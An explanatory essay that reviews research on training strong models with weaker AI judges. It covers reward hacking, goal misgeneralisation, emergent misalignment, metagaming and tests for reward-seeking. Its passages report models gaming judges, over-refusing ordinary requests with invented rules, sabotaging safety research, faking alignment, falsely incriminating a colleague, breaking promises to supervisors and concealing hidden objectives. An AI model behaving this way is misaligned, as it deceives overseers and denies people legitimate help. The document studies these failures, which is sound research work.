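Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer, *K* the KL divergence that developers allow, and σ the standard deviation of quality, the gain in true quality is at most

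σ √(2 × min{*K*, log(1 + 2*pM*)}),

where *p* is the fraction of possible answers that are relevant to a given request.

The bound combines two limits. Moving a model by a KL divergence of *K* can raise the average of a normally distributed quality by at most σ√(2*K*). And *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, of which about 2*pM* are relevant, so no use of the data can do better than picking the best of those relevant answers.

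If the relevant data amounts to 1,000 comparisons (*pM* = 1,000), the logarithm is 7.6 and the gain is at most 3.9σ. A KL divergence above 7.6 can't raise that ceiling and may lead to over-optimisation. With a thousand times as much data, the ceiling rises only to 5.4σ. The proof assumes that the qualities of different answers are independent, so a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. Real reward models do generalise between answers, but the same square-root-of-logarithm pattern explained 97% to 99% of the variation in experiments with scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and a 70-billion-parameter gold model.

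A frozen supervisor trained on a fixed set of comparisons could therefore improve the stronger model up to a limit, and collecting more comparisons would raise that limit only slowly.

### Small judges in real training

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to Lee's arrangement. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. Its only reward for the content of its answers was the verdict of a smaller, frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only for measurement.

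The judge could solve about 67% of the test problems. The model started slightly below that and peaked at 72.6%, so the judge trained a model to outperform it. Training directly on correct answers raised accuracy to 77.3%. After the peak, the judge's scores kept rising while the model's accuracy fell, because the model was learning to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. This reward hacking happened faster with an even weaker judge.

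Replacing a judge with a weaker one changes both the judge's quality and the gap between judge and model, so the comparison can't show which of the two matters. Wang (2026) tried to separate them in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, using 12 pairings of small models and frozen judges on school mathematics. The better a judge was at telling right answers from wrong ones before training, the less deeply training fooled it. The size of the gap was a less reliable predictor. A 3-billion-parameter judge was further ahead of the 0.5-billion-parameter model it scored than a 7-billion-parameter judge was of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, yet training fooled the 3-billion-parameter judge 3.5 times sooner.

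The damage varied widely. In the worst case, which used a 1-billion-parameter judge, the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%, while the share of its answers that the judge accepted rose from 62% to 100%. With the 7-billion-parameter judge just mentioned, accuracy stayed flat. The wrong answers that judges accepted were often fluent and almost right. In one, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

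Wang cautions that 12 pairings are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than the model it scored, and that judge could solve the problems about as well as the model, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that are clearly weaker than the models they score.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used a 4-billion-parameter judge to train models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters on creative writing, and measured quality with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. When the small judge reasoned before giving its verdict, quality peaked after about 130 training steps for the 8-billion-parameter model, after about 320 for the 4-billion-parameter model, and near the end of the run at 460 for the smaller ones. A larger model may therefore find a judge's weaknesses sooner. Gao and colleagues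 measured the peak by KL divergence instead of training steps, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

When the judge gave its verdict without reasoning first, the 8-billion-parameter model kept improving for most of the run and got the highest rating of any combination. A judge half the size of the model it scores can evidently be useful for a long time. But these ratings come from another language model trained on Reddit votes, and in one of the other runs, 94% of the trained model's stories began with the same line.

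These studies support Gao and colleagues' finding that a better scorer withstands more optimisation. It is still unclear whether a more capable model exploits the same scorer faster.

### Good test results and bad training

Developers usually choose a judge by testing it on a fixed set of outputs. This test may not predict how the judge will behave in training, because training changes the outputs the judge has to score.

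Raychev and colleagues found that judges that reasoned first were more accurate on a fixed set of stories than judges that gave only a verdict, at every size they tested. But when the judges were used to train a model, the verdict-only judges produced the better model in seven of eight comparisons. The two kinds of judge had been trained by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause of this difference. One judge also produced a better model at 79.2% accuracy than it did after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

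Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a similar mismatch in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained judges to imitate a gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, and then used the trained judges to train models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows each judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test, where 100 is perfect, and the result of training a model on that judge's scores.

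| Judge | Agreement on the test | The model's gold scores in training |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell by the end |
| 14B, no reasoning, with a rubric for each request | 89.7 | Fell by the end |
| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 85.1 | Stayed low |
| 4B, reasoning learned first from the gold judge | 85.9 | Became very high |
| 8B, reasoning learned first from the gold judge | 89.3 | Became very high |

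The two 4-billion-parameter judges performed almost identically in the test, and the 14-billion-parameter judge with rubrics beat both. A developer could not have worked out from the middle column which judges to use.

The results in the last two rows are also less successful than they look. When the researchers read the outputs of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained by the 4-billion-parameter judge, they found that it was refusing ordinary requests, inventing rules that forbade them, and praising its own refusals. The gold judge gave these outputs high scores. By doing the same on a creative writing benchmark, the model reached a win rate of about 90%, fooling GPT-4.1, a much larger judge that took no part in its training.

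This weakens every experiment in which another model, the gold model, measures the true quality, including those by Gao, Aouad, Raychev and their colleagues. A fall in the gold score is good evidence of over-optimisation, but a rise might mean that the gold model has the same flaw as the scorer.

### When the environment changes

A supervisor's reward can also fail in a new environment, even if it fitted the old one perfectly. Suppose the supervisor learned its reward by watching experienced staff at one hospital make decisions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that behaviour can't distinguish between rewards that give each action the same expected value but divide it differently among the action's possible consequences. The expected value depends on how likely each consequence is, so rewards that agree at one hospital can disagree at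 another where those likelihoods differ.

At the first hospital, switching databases overnight goes smoothly 90% of the time and causes an outage 10% of the time. Staff value a smooth switch at 1 and an outage at −5, so switching is worth 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Waiting is worth 0, so they switch. A supervisor that scored both a smooth switch and an outage at 0.4 would agree with every decision, even though it gives outages no penalty. At a second hospital, half of such switches cause an outage. By the staff's values, switching there is worth −2, so they would wait, but the supervisor would still score switching at 0.4 and recommend it.

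The disagreement can be as large as anyone likes. Suppose an action has two possible consequences, and the first has probability *p* in the old environment and *q* in the new one. Add *k*(1 − *p*) to the reward for the first consequence and subtract *kp* from the reward for the second. In the old environment, the expected change is

*p* × *k*(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*) × *kp* = 0,

so behaviour there stays the same. In the new environment, the expected change is *k*(*q* − *p*). Since *k* can be any number, a reward that perfectly explains behaviour in the old environment can be wrong by any amount in the new one.

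This *non-transfer* result assumes that the reward can depend on an action's consequences, that the new environment changes how likely those consequences are, and that the supervisor learns only from behaviour in the old environment. It holds even if the supervisor knows that behaviour perfectly, so more observations of the same kind wouldn't help. But it shows only that a wrong reward can fit the evidence, not that the supervisor will learn one. A language model trained on text about hospitals has other evidence that outages are bad. Research in 2021 showed that observing decisions in several environments also reduces the ambiguity.

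### Finding a flaw without looking for it

The stronger model can learn to exploit the supervisor's mistakes without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose it is writing a plan that involves calendars and happens to use a phrase that makes the supervisor overrate the plan. The next update makes the phrase more likely, and after enough updates it appears in every plan. Someone who checked the model's reasoning for signs of deception would find only thoughts about calendars, because training reinforced the phrase without the model ever reasoning about its effect on the supervisor.

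*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run that collapsed in this way. The model stopped solving problems and produced only short phrases that normally introduce a solution. The judge, a model with 72 billion parameters, consistently rewarded them, even though it could compare each answer with the correct one.

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) found they could predict which flaw training will exploit first by multiplying how often the model already produces a certain kind of empty answer by how often the judge accepts it. They call the product the flaw's *exposure*.

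Suppose one in 20 of the hospital model's plans hides a gap behind technical jargon, which fools the supervisor 30% of the time. One in 200 falsely claims official approval, which fools the supervisor 90% of the time. Jargon then earns an undeserved reward in 1.5% of all plans, and false claims of approval do so in only 0.45%. Training should therefore reinforce the jargon first, even though each use of it is less likely to fool the supervisor.

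Of the 36 main training runs, 12 led to exploitation. The flaw with the highest exposure was exploited first in all 12, while the flaw that the judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six. Once the first flaw had spread through the outputs, another that the judge accepted more often could replace it.

Exploitation happened only on difficult problems. The training method compared eight answers to each problem and weighted each answer by how many standard deviations its reward was above or below the group's average. An accepted answer gets a weight of about 2.5 in the update if it is the only one the judge accepts, but about 0.5 if it is one of six. On a hard problem, an empty answer that fools the judge may be the only one to earn a reward, so it has a large effect. This is a problem for Lee's proposal, since difficult problems are the main reason to use a stronger model.

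The main limitation is that Lyu and colleagues taught the model to produce these empty answers before training began. The original model gave only 19 in about 175,000 answers, and runs without this preparation showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The experiments show which flaw spreads first when a model already produces several, but not how often training alone would produce one. The empty answers were also much cruder than a fluent plan with a subtle mistake.

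### Keeping the model close to its starting point

Developers often use a KL penalty to limit over-optimisation, but the measured benefits are disappointing. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true quality depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. When Liu and colleagues added a KL penalty to training with judges that don't reason, the models still hacked the reward.

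But the penalty also holds back real improvement. Raychev and colleagues tried five strengths, and the weakest gave the best results. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122, on a scale like the one used to rank chess players. The best setting might be even lower, and it would probably differ for another judge or a longer run.

In principle, a KL penalty offers no protection against sufficiently heavy-tailed errors. With the second supervisor from earlier, about one plan in a trillion has an error above 10,000. Moving 1% of the model's output to such plans would raise the average score by about 150 without improving quality, and the KL divergence would be less than 0.3. This exact case is unrealistic because training would almost never come across such a rare plan, but it shows that a model can stay close to its starting point on average and still learn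 to exploit a rare, very large error.

### Stopping early

Developers could avoid the decline by stopping training at the peak, but only if they could see it. In Raychev and colleagues' main comparison of 4-billion-parameter judges, the model trained by the reasoning judge peaked at a gold rating of 803 and had fallen to 501 by the end of training. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, most models eventually earned the highest possible score from the judge that trained them, even as the gold judge's scores fell, so a developer who saw only the training scores would not have noticed the decline.

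Kenton and colleagues point out that without correct answers, nobody can identify the best time to stop training. Stopping at the first sign of exploitation may be too early. In 33 of Wang's 42 runs, accuracy on the training problems peaked after the judge had begun to accept many more wrong answers.

The hospital could have experts examine a sample of plans every week and stop optimising when the plans get worse. This takes experts' time and only works for plans that they can judge. It also uses a small amount of information about results to choose the model.

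### Several scorers, and scorers that report doubt

An *ensemble* averages the scores of several supervisors, so one supervisor's mistake counts for less. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes ensembles as a practical way to estimate how uncertain a score is. Aouad and colleagues cite work showing that ensembles can reduce over-optimisation.

In the earlier example of 100 plans, averaging four supervisors with independent errors reduces the error's variance from 1 to 0.25, which raises the winning plan's expected quality from 1.77 to 2.24. But if the correlation between any two supervisors' errors is 0.8, the variance falls only to 0.85 and the expected quality rises only to 1.84. In both cases, using four supervisors takes four times as much computation as using one.

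Supervisors are likely to make correlated errors if they started from the same language model or learned from the same data. In the medical and scientific training runs described earlier, averaging five judges did no better than using the best one. Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight verdicts per answer from the same judge, and the model being trained still learned to exploit that judge, because repetition removes only the random part of a judge's error.

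A supervisor could instead report how uncertain it is, and developers could subtract a penalty for uncertainty from its score. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof that such pessimism can succeed where training on the plain estimate fails, provided the preference data covers the relevant answers well enough. But pessimism also penalises good ideas that are unfamiliar. The hospital's supervisor would give plan C, the calendar changes it can't follow, an even lower score. The penalty also depends on the supervisor detecting its own uncertainty, and the supervisor would report little uncertainty about a plan that fools it completely.

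### Patching flaws and adding a critic

Developers can look for flaws before training begins. Lyu and colleagues measured exposure with 4,000 sampled answers, about 5% of the number in one training run. But fixing flaws one at a time may not be enough. In four runs, they blocked one flaw with a fixed rule, and each time the model learned to exploit another. They had predicted the new flaw in three of the four runs. This kind of audit can also find only flaws that someone has thought to test for.

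Kenton and colleagues used the stronger model to find the flaws. In their version of *debate*, one copy of the model solves the problem and another, the critic, argues that the solution is wrong. The judge reads both and decides whether the answer is correct, and the critic gets a higher reward when the judge rejects it. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, closing 45% of the gap to training on correct answers. More importantly, accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of falling. When the researchers weakened the judge further, an extra round of debate compensated for this.

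Debate also made training slower. Only half of each batch trained the model to solve problems, and the researchers had to cut each update to a quarter of its original size to keep training stable. In early experiments, the critic also learned to exploit the judge. Its criticisms grew longer, and the judge sided with it on almost every problem.

Limiting each criticism to 150 words prevented this, but it also restricts what a critic can explain. That length may be enough to point out an error in a sum, but it is much less likely to be enough for plan C, where a critic might have to explain how two of 400 calendar changes interfere with each other.

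## Satisfying the scorer and sharing its aims

Suppose the hospital finds a supervisor with no flaws to exploit, and it scores every plan accurately throughout training. The stronger model ends up writing plans that earn high scores, but the hospital still won't know why the model writes them.

The model may have acquired the supervisor's aim of preserving the patients' records. It may instead have learned to predict what the supervisor rewards and write whatever will score highest. Or it may have picked up a habit that happens to score well, such as always keeping the old database for a week.

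Suppose checking the copied records takes one week in every training task. Each kind of model keeps the old database for a week, and the supervisor scores its plan 0.8. Later the hospital moves a much larger archive, which takes three weeks to check. The table shows how long each model would keep the old database.

| Task | Wants the records to survive | Predicts the score | Has the habit |
|---|---|---|---|
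| Training tasks | One week | One week | One week |
| Archive, scored by the same supervisor | Three weeks | Three weeks | One week |
| Archive, and the model knows nobody will score the plan | Three weeks | Training doesn't settle this | One week |
| Archive, scored by a new supervisor that rewards saving on storage | Three weeks | Deletes it at once | One week |

A developer can't tell these models apart by their scores, because all three write the same plans in training and earn 0.8 for them. Suppose the developer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model learns the habit, a 30% chance that it learns score prediction, and a 20% chance that it learns the shared aim. Each possibility fits every training score equally well, so by Bayes' rule the odds stay at 5:3:2 however many scored plans the developer sees. What the model learns depends on other things, including its earlier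 knowledge and aims, which pattern its network learns most easily, and how varied the training tasks are. A real model may also learn a mixture.

### Whether reward becomes the goal

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that policy-gradient methods, which use the supervisor's scores to update the model's weights, generally don't produce an agent that wants reward, although reinforcement learning is often described that way. On his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded output. If the model was working out how to protect the records when it wrote a careful plan, a high score makes it more likely to think that way again, but doesn't create thoughts about scores. A model would most directly come to want reward if it were already acting on thoughts about reward, because training would then strengthen them.

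Turner imagines a robot that a person trains to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a reward button. The robot later works out what the button does and could press it itself. But training has strengthened its thoughts about rubbish, not about the button. It can also foresee that pressing the button would train it to press the button instead of tidying up, so if it cares about tidying up, it has a reason to leave the button alone.

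Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing models that want reward, just as evolution selected for leaving descendants but people mostly care about other things. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that always accompanies it. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours reaching red objects as strongly as wanting reward.

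Another reason for optimism is that language models already have concepts such as honesty before reinforcement learning begins. Turner suspects that training can more easily build on a network's existing abstractions than create new ones. A model that has read millions of honest and dishonest announcements doesn't have to learn what lying is from a few hundred hospital plans. When the supervisor penalizes a false deadline, the update may strengthen a general concept that already applies to press releases and laboratory logs.

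However, the same reading gives the model concepts of reward, graders and cheating. A robot trained from scratch starts with no thoughts about reward to strengthen, but a language model may be thinking about its grader from the start of reinforcement learning. Turner wrote in 2022 that he had not yet analysed how starting from a pretrained language model would change his argument. He also accepted that training on varied tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, because they help with both mazes and sonnets, while thoughts about mazes help only with mazes. But he added that such training selects just as strongly for models that simply do the tasks.

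The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer gwern's opposing argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The two sides may disagree partly because they have different algorithms in mind. Turner agrees that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as maximising reward, would pursue reward, but he doesn't think real training produces anything like it.

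Even if Turner is right, the supervisor's aims may not transfer. He expects a trained agent to pursue something that correlated with reward in the past, and keeping old databases for a week fits that description just as well as protecting patients does. So the optimistic case also requires that training strengthen the right concept.

### Why a capable model might learn to predict its scorer

A model that predicts its supervisor's scores will outscore one that shares the supervisor's aims whenever the scores depart from those aims in a predictable way. Suppose the supervisor overrates one plan in 50, and a model that anticipates this gains 0.2 on that plan. The average advantage is only 0.004 per plan, but training favours prediction every time such a plan comes up. If the scores are always accurate, the advantage disappears. But Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring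 Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model that has already learned to predict the supervisor then gets full marks, so training cannot correct it.

There is evidence that capable models come to think about their scorers. In an OpenAI post, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined versions of the company's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They use *metagaming* to mean reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. As training went on, metagaming became more common in alignment tests, ability tests and games. The share of alignment-test answers in which the model remarked that it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training included no alignment tasks. The model also searched its environment more often for a grading program.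 In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that AI agents that had misbehaved during a test seemed mainly interested in how the test's scorer worked.

Thinking about a scorer doesn't prove that a model aims to please it. In the o3 study, metagaming accompanied both good and bad behaviour, and in many of the alignment tests the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed high. In one of these tests, the model reasoned more about oversight as training went on, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no case of the model taking on a villainous persona.

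A model could also keep aims it had before training. Højmark and colleagues distinguish between a model that values approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect some other goal, for example by avoiding changes to its weights. Suppose the hospital's stronger model wants to keep control of the database. It might write careful plans because a low score would lead to an update that changes it. Each plan earns 0.8, and the update strengthens the reasoning behind the plan, including the decision to behave well for now. This could happen even if the supervisor makes no mistakes, but the model must have a stable aim and be able to reason about its own training.

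Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of MONA. If developers give a model a lasting "character", it may pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning didn't directly encourage. MONA removes the incentive training would otherwise create, but doesn't remove a motive the model already has. A good character might also last, as the model's reluctance to mention nationality did in the loan experiment.

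### Competent agents with the wrong goal

The clearest evidence that accurate rewards can teach the wrong goal comes from video games. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to collect a coin in CoinRun, a game with obstacles and enemies. The only reward was 10 for collecting the coin, exactly as the designers intended. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

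*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. This differs from reward hacking, in which the reward itself is at fault. It is also potentially more dangerous than a general loss of ability, because a competent agent pursuing the wrong goal can do more harm than a confused one.

A success rate can hide the difference between satisfying a scorer and sharing its aims. In the paper *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels didn't seek out the coin, and kept moving to the right after passing it. It still got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

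Langosco and colleagues found other versions of the same problem. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape. In another game, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key made sense. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, even though it didn't need them all. A hospital model could similarly come to value backups for their own sake and keep making them after the records were safe.

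More varied training often helps. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But no fixed amount of variation is reliably enough. When Langosco and colleagues placed cheese at random within a corner region of a maze, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

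In the hospital example, developers could include some migrations that take three days to check and others that take three weeks. The supervisor would mark down plans that followed the one-week habit, and training could correct the habit. This wouldn't distinguish a model that aims to protect the records from one that predicts the score, because both would adapt. Developers would also have to realise that the length of the check matters.

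These agents were small networks trained from scratch, so they had no concept of a coin or its value before training. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitute goals that are easier to pick up than the intended one. For a game-playing network, "go right" was apparently easier to learn than "find the coin". For a language model that already has a concept of honesty, "don't lie" may be easier to learn than a long list of phrases the supervisor dislikes. The experiments show that an accurate reward doesn't guarantee the right goal, but they don't show how often a pretrained model would learn the wrong one.

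### When cheating spreads

Experiments with language models suggest that how a model interprets its behaviour can affect what it learns from the reward. The scores were inaccurate because they rewarded cheating on coding tasks. But researchers could keep the reward the same, change how they described the cheating, and see whether the model behaved differently elsewhere.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported such a result in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They told a model about possible hacks, either in its instructions or through extra training documents, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where it could cheat. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat also sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals and pretended to share their trainers'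 aims. This is an example of *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow training leads to broad misconduct.

When the instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated, but its misconduct didn't spread. Researchers call this technique *inoculation prompting*. A plausible explanation is that a model has learned from human writing to associate cheating with other kinds of bad behaviour. Training may strengthen that association if the model cheats against its instructions, but not if they permit the cheating, because the model is then doing what it was asked.

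Jose and Stastny tested this on a different model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with 103 coding problems whose tests contained errors. The model could pass by ending the program before any test ran or by writing in the expected answers. They measured misconduct as the average of ten ratings, including how often the model tried to stop the introduction of a monitoring system. Five runs with ordinary instructions scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Runs with inoculation prompting scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Both sets of runs trained on the same reward and produced models that cheated, but the models behaved differently elsewhere.

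This supports Turner's view that reward strengthens whatever led to the behaviour. It also suggests that developers of a weak supervisor could try explaining the reasons for its preferences to the stronger model. If the hospital explained why the supervisor prefers careful plans, the stronger model might learn more of the reason and less of the scoring pattern, though nobody has shown that this works for good behaviour.

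Results differ across the replications on how reliably learning to cheat leads to broader misconduct. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute trained four models from the Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS families for *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. When the instructions described the hacks but asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat in most runs. The broader misconduct was inconsistent and often rare. In one of their most misaligned runs, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model behaved badly in 12.8% of cases, averaged over six tests. Most of that came from one test, in which the model falsely incriminated a colleague to gain influence 65% of the time, while its average on the other five was about 2.4%. GPT-OSS-120B showed hardly any increase in misconduct when it learned to cheat from the instructions.

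Inoculation didn't clearly help in the experiments by Golechha, Black and Bloom either. A reader commented on their post that the instruction encouraging the model to hack had produced the highest average rate of misconduct. One of the researchers agreed that the rates were too low and too uncertain to conclude much from them. The difference from Anthropic's result could come from the models, the training tasks or chance.

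Cheating can also spread without any wider change in a model's character. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that hacks learned in a small, open test environment generalised to new domains, and treats reward hacking as distinct from broader misalignment.

Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model before reinforcement learning instead of through its instructions. They trained it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, even when challenged in a debate. But the documents did not stop misconduct from spreading once the model had learned to cheat. Its misconduct scores rose to between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any run without the documents.

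Documents did work when they created a new association instead of opposing an existing one. In another experiment, Jose and Stastny trained the model on documents linking reward hacking with a preference for judging actions by their consequences. After the model learned to cheat, its answers to ethical questions reflected that preference more often. Learning to cheat without those documents made no meaningful difference to its answers. They tested only one model in one environment, and more documents or a different training method might have worked better. Still, a stronger model's sincere-sounding agreement with the supervisor's values is weak evidence of how it will behave after further training.

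### Testing for shared aims

Developers can look for behaviour that differs depending on whether the model has learned a habit, shares the supervisor's aim or predicts its score. The archive migration reveals the habit, because a model that has it will keep old databases for a week even if the supervisor is still scoring. Separating a shared aim from score prediction is harder, since both lead to good plans whenever a reliable supervisor is present.

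One way to test whether a model shares the scorer's aims is to give it tasks that nobody will score, like growing the second vial of cells over the holiday. But the test only works if the model believes that nobody is watching. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that chose the users' preference over a grader's because it thought the test would reward that choice. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a model that responded to almost any question about reward by reasoning in layers about what the testers wanted it to think they wanted, and its answers were open to nearly any interpretation.

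Developers can also change what the model believes about the scorer. Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of a model on artificial documents with opposite claims. One copy learned that graders reward a certain behaviour and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite, and the other copy learned the reverse. In the accompanying post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they define the measurement as

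grader gap = rate when the grader rewards the behaviour − rate when the grader rewards its opposite,

with the leadership taking the other side each time. If a model always follows the grader, the gap is 100 percentage points. If it always follows the leadership, the gap is −100. A model with a fixed habit has a gap of about zero, and so does a model committed to honesty whatever anyone prefers. To tell those two apart, developers would still need an unfamiliar task like the archive migration.

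They applied this to versions of o3 from before its safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it couldn't finish its task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of o3's training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
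| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded. The same tendency grew during training in coding tasks, where the researchers used harmless preferences, such as which of two ways to write a loop. The tests covered versions of a single model, and its graders were not chosen for having trustworthy values. The results show that reinforcement learning can make a model more responsive to its scorer, but not that training on a weak supervisor's scores must do so.

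To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each copy's results consistently favoured the party it had learned to please. The method also detected a difference in two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat at coding. The one based on gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 86 points on a coding preference, compared with 33 for the original model. The gap changed far less for the other, which was based on Kimi K2.5. Neither had shown much broader misconduct in other tests, so a model can become more focused on its scorer without becoming generally malicious.

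For the hospital, the equivalent test would teach one copy of the stronger model that the supervisor now rewards saving on storage while the hospital wants every backup kept. It would teach the other copy the reverse. A large gap between the copies' behavior would be strong evidence of score prediction. A small gap would be less informative, because the model might not have absorbed the new belief deeply enough to act on it, as happened with Jose and Stastny's documents. The test also can't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect a hidden aim, since both would do what the supervisor rewards.

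Inspecting the model's reasoning might help to tell these apart, but the written reasoning is an incomplete record. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of o3 wrote about graders in 30–32% of cases but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. Safety training can make the record harder to interpret. In a test of whether o3 would falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% in the late version to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The OpenAI researchers don't yet know whether the model learned better motives or stopped writing about its grader. In a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

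Developers can look at a network's internal activity as well as its words. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Awareness alone doesn't show what the model is aiming for. Jose and Stastny note that models often represent beliefs implanted by documents much as they represent real knowledge, but their experiment shows that such beliefs may not guide later learning. Finding a representation of patient safety inside the hospital's model would therefore not be enough to show that the model aims for it. In principle, developers could suppress the model's representation of the supervisor while it plans the archive migration. If it then deleted the old database early, that would suggest that its caution had depended on the expected score, though the suppression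 might also have damaged other parts of its reasoning.

Researchers can test such methods on a model whose aim they already know. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which four teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. Its developers had trained it to exploit systematic biases in reward models and to conceal this. The replication releases a similar model publicly, so other researchers can check whether their methods find the planted objective. An aim that arises by itself during training may be harder to find, because nobody will know what to look for.
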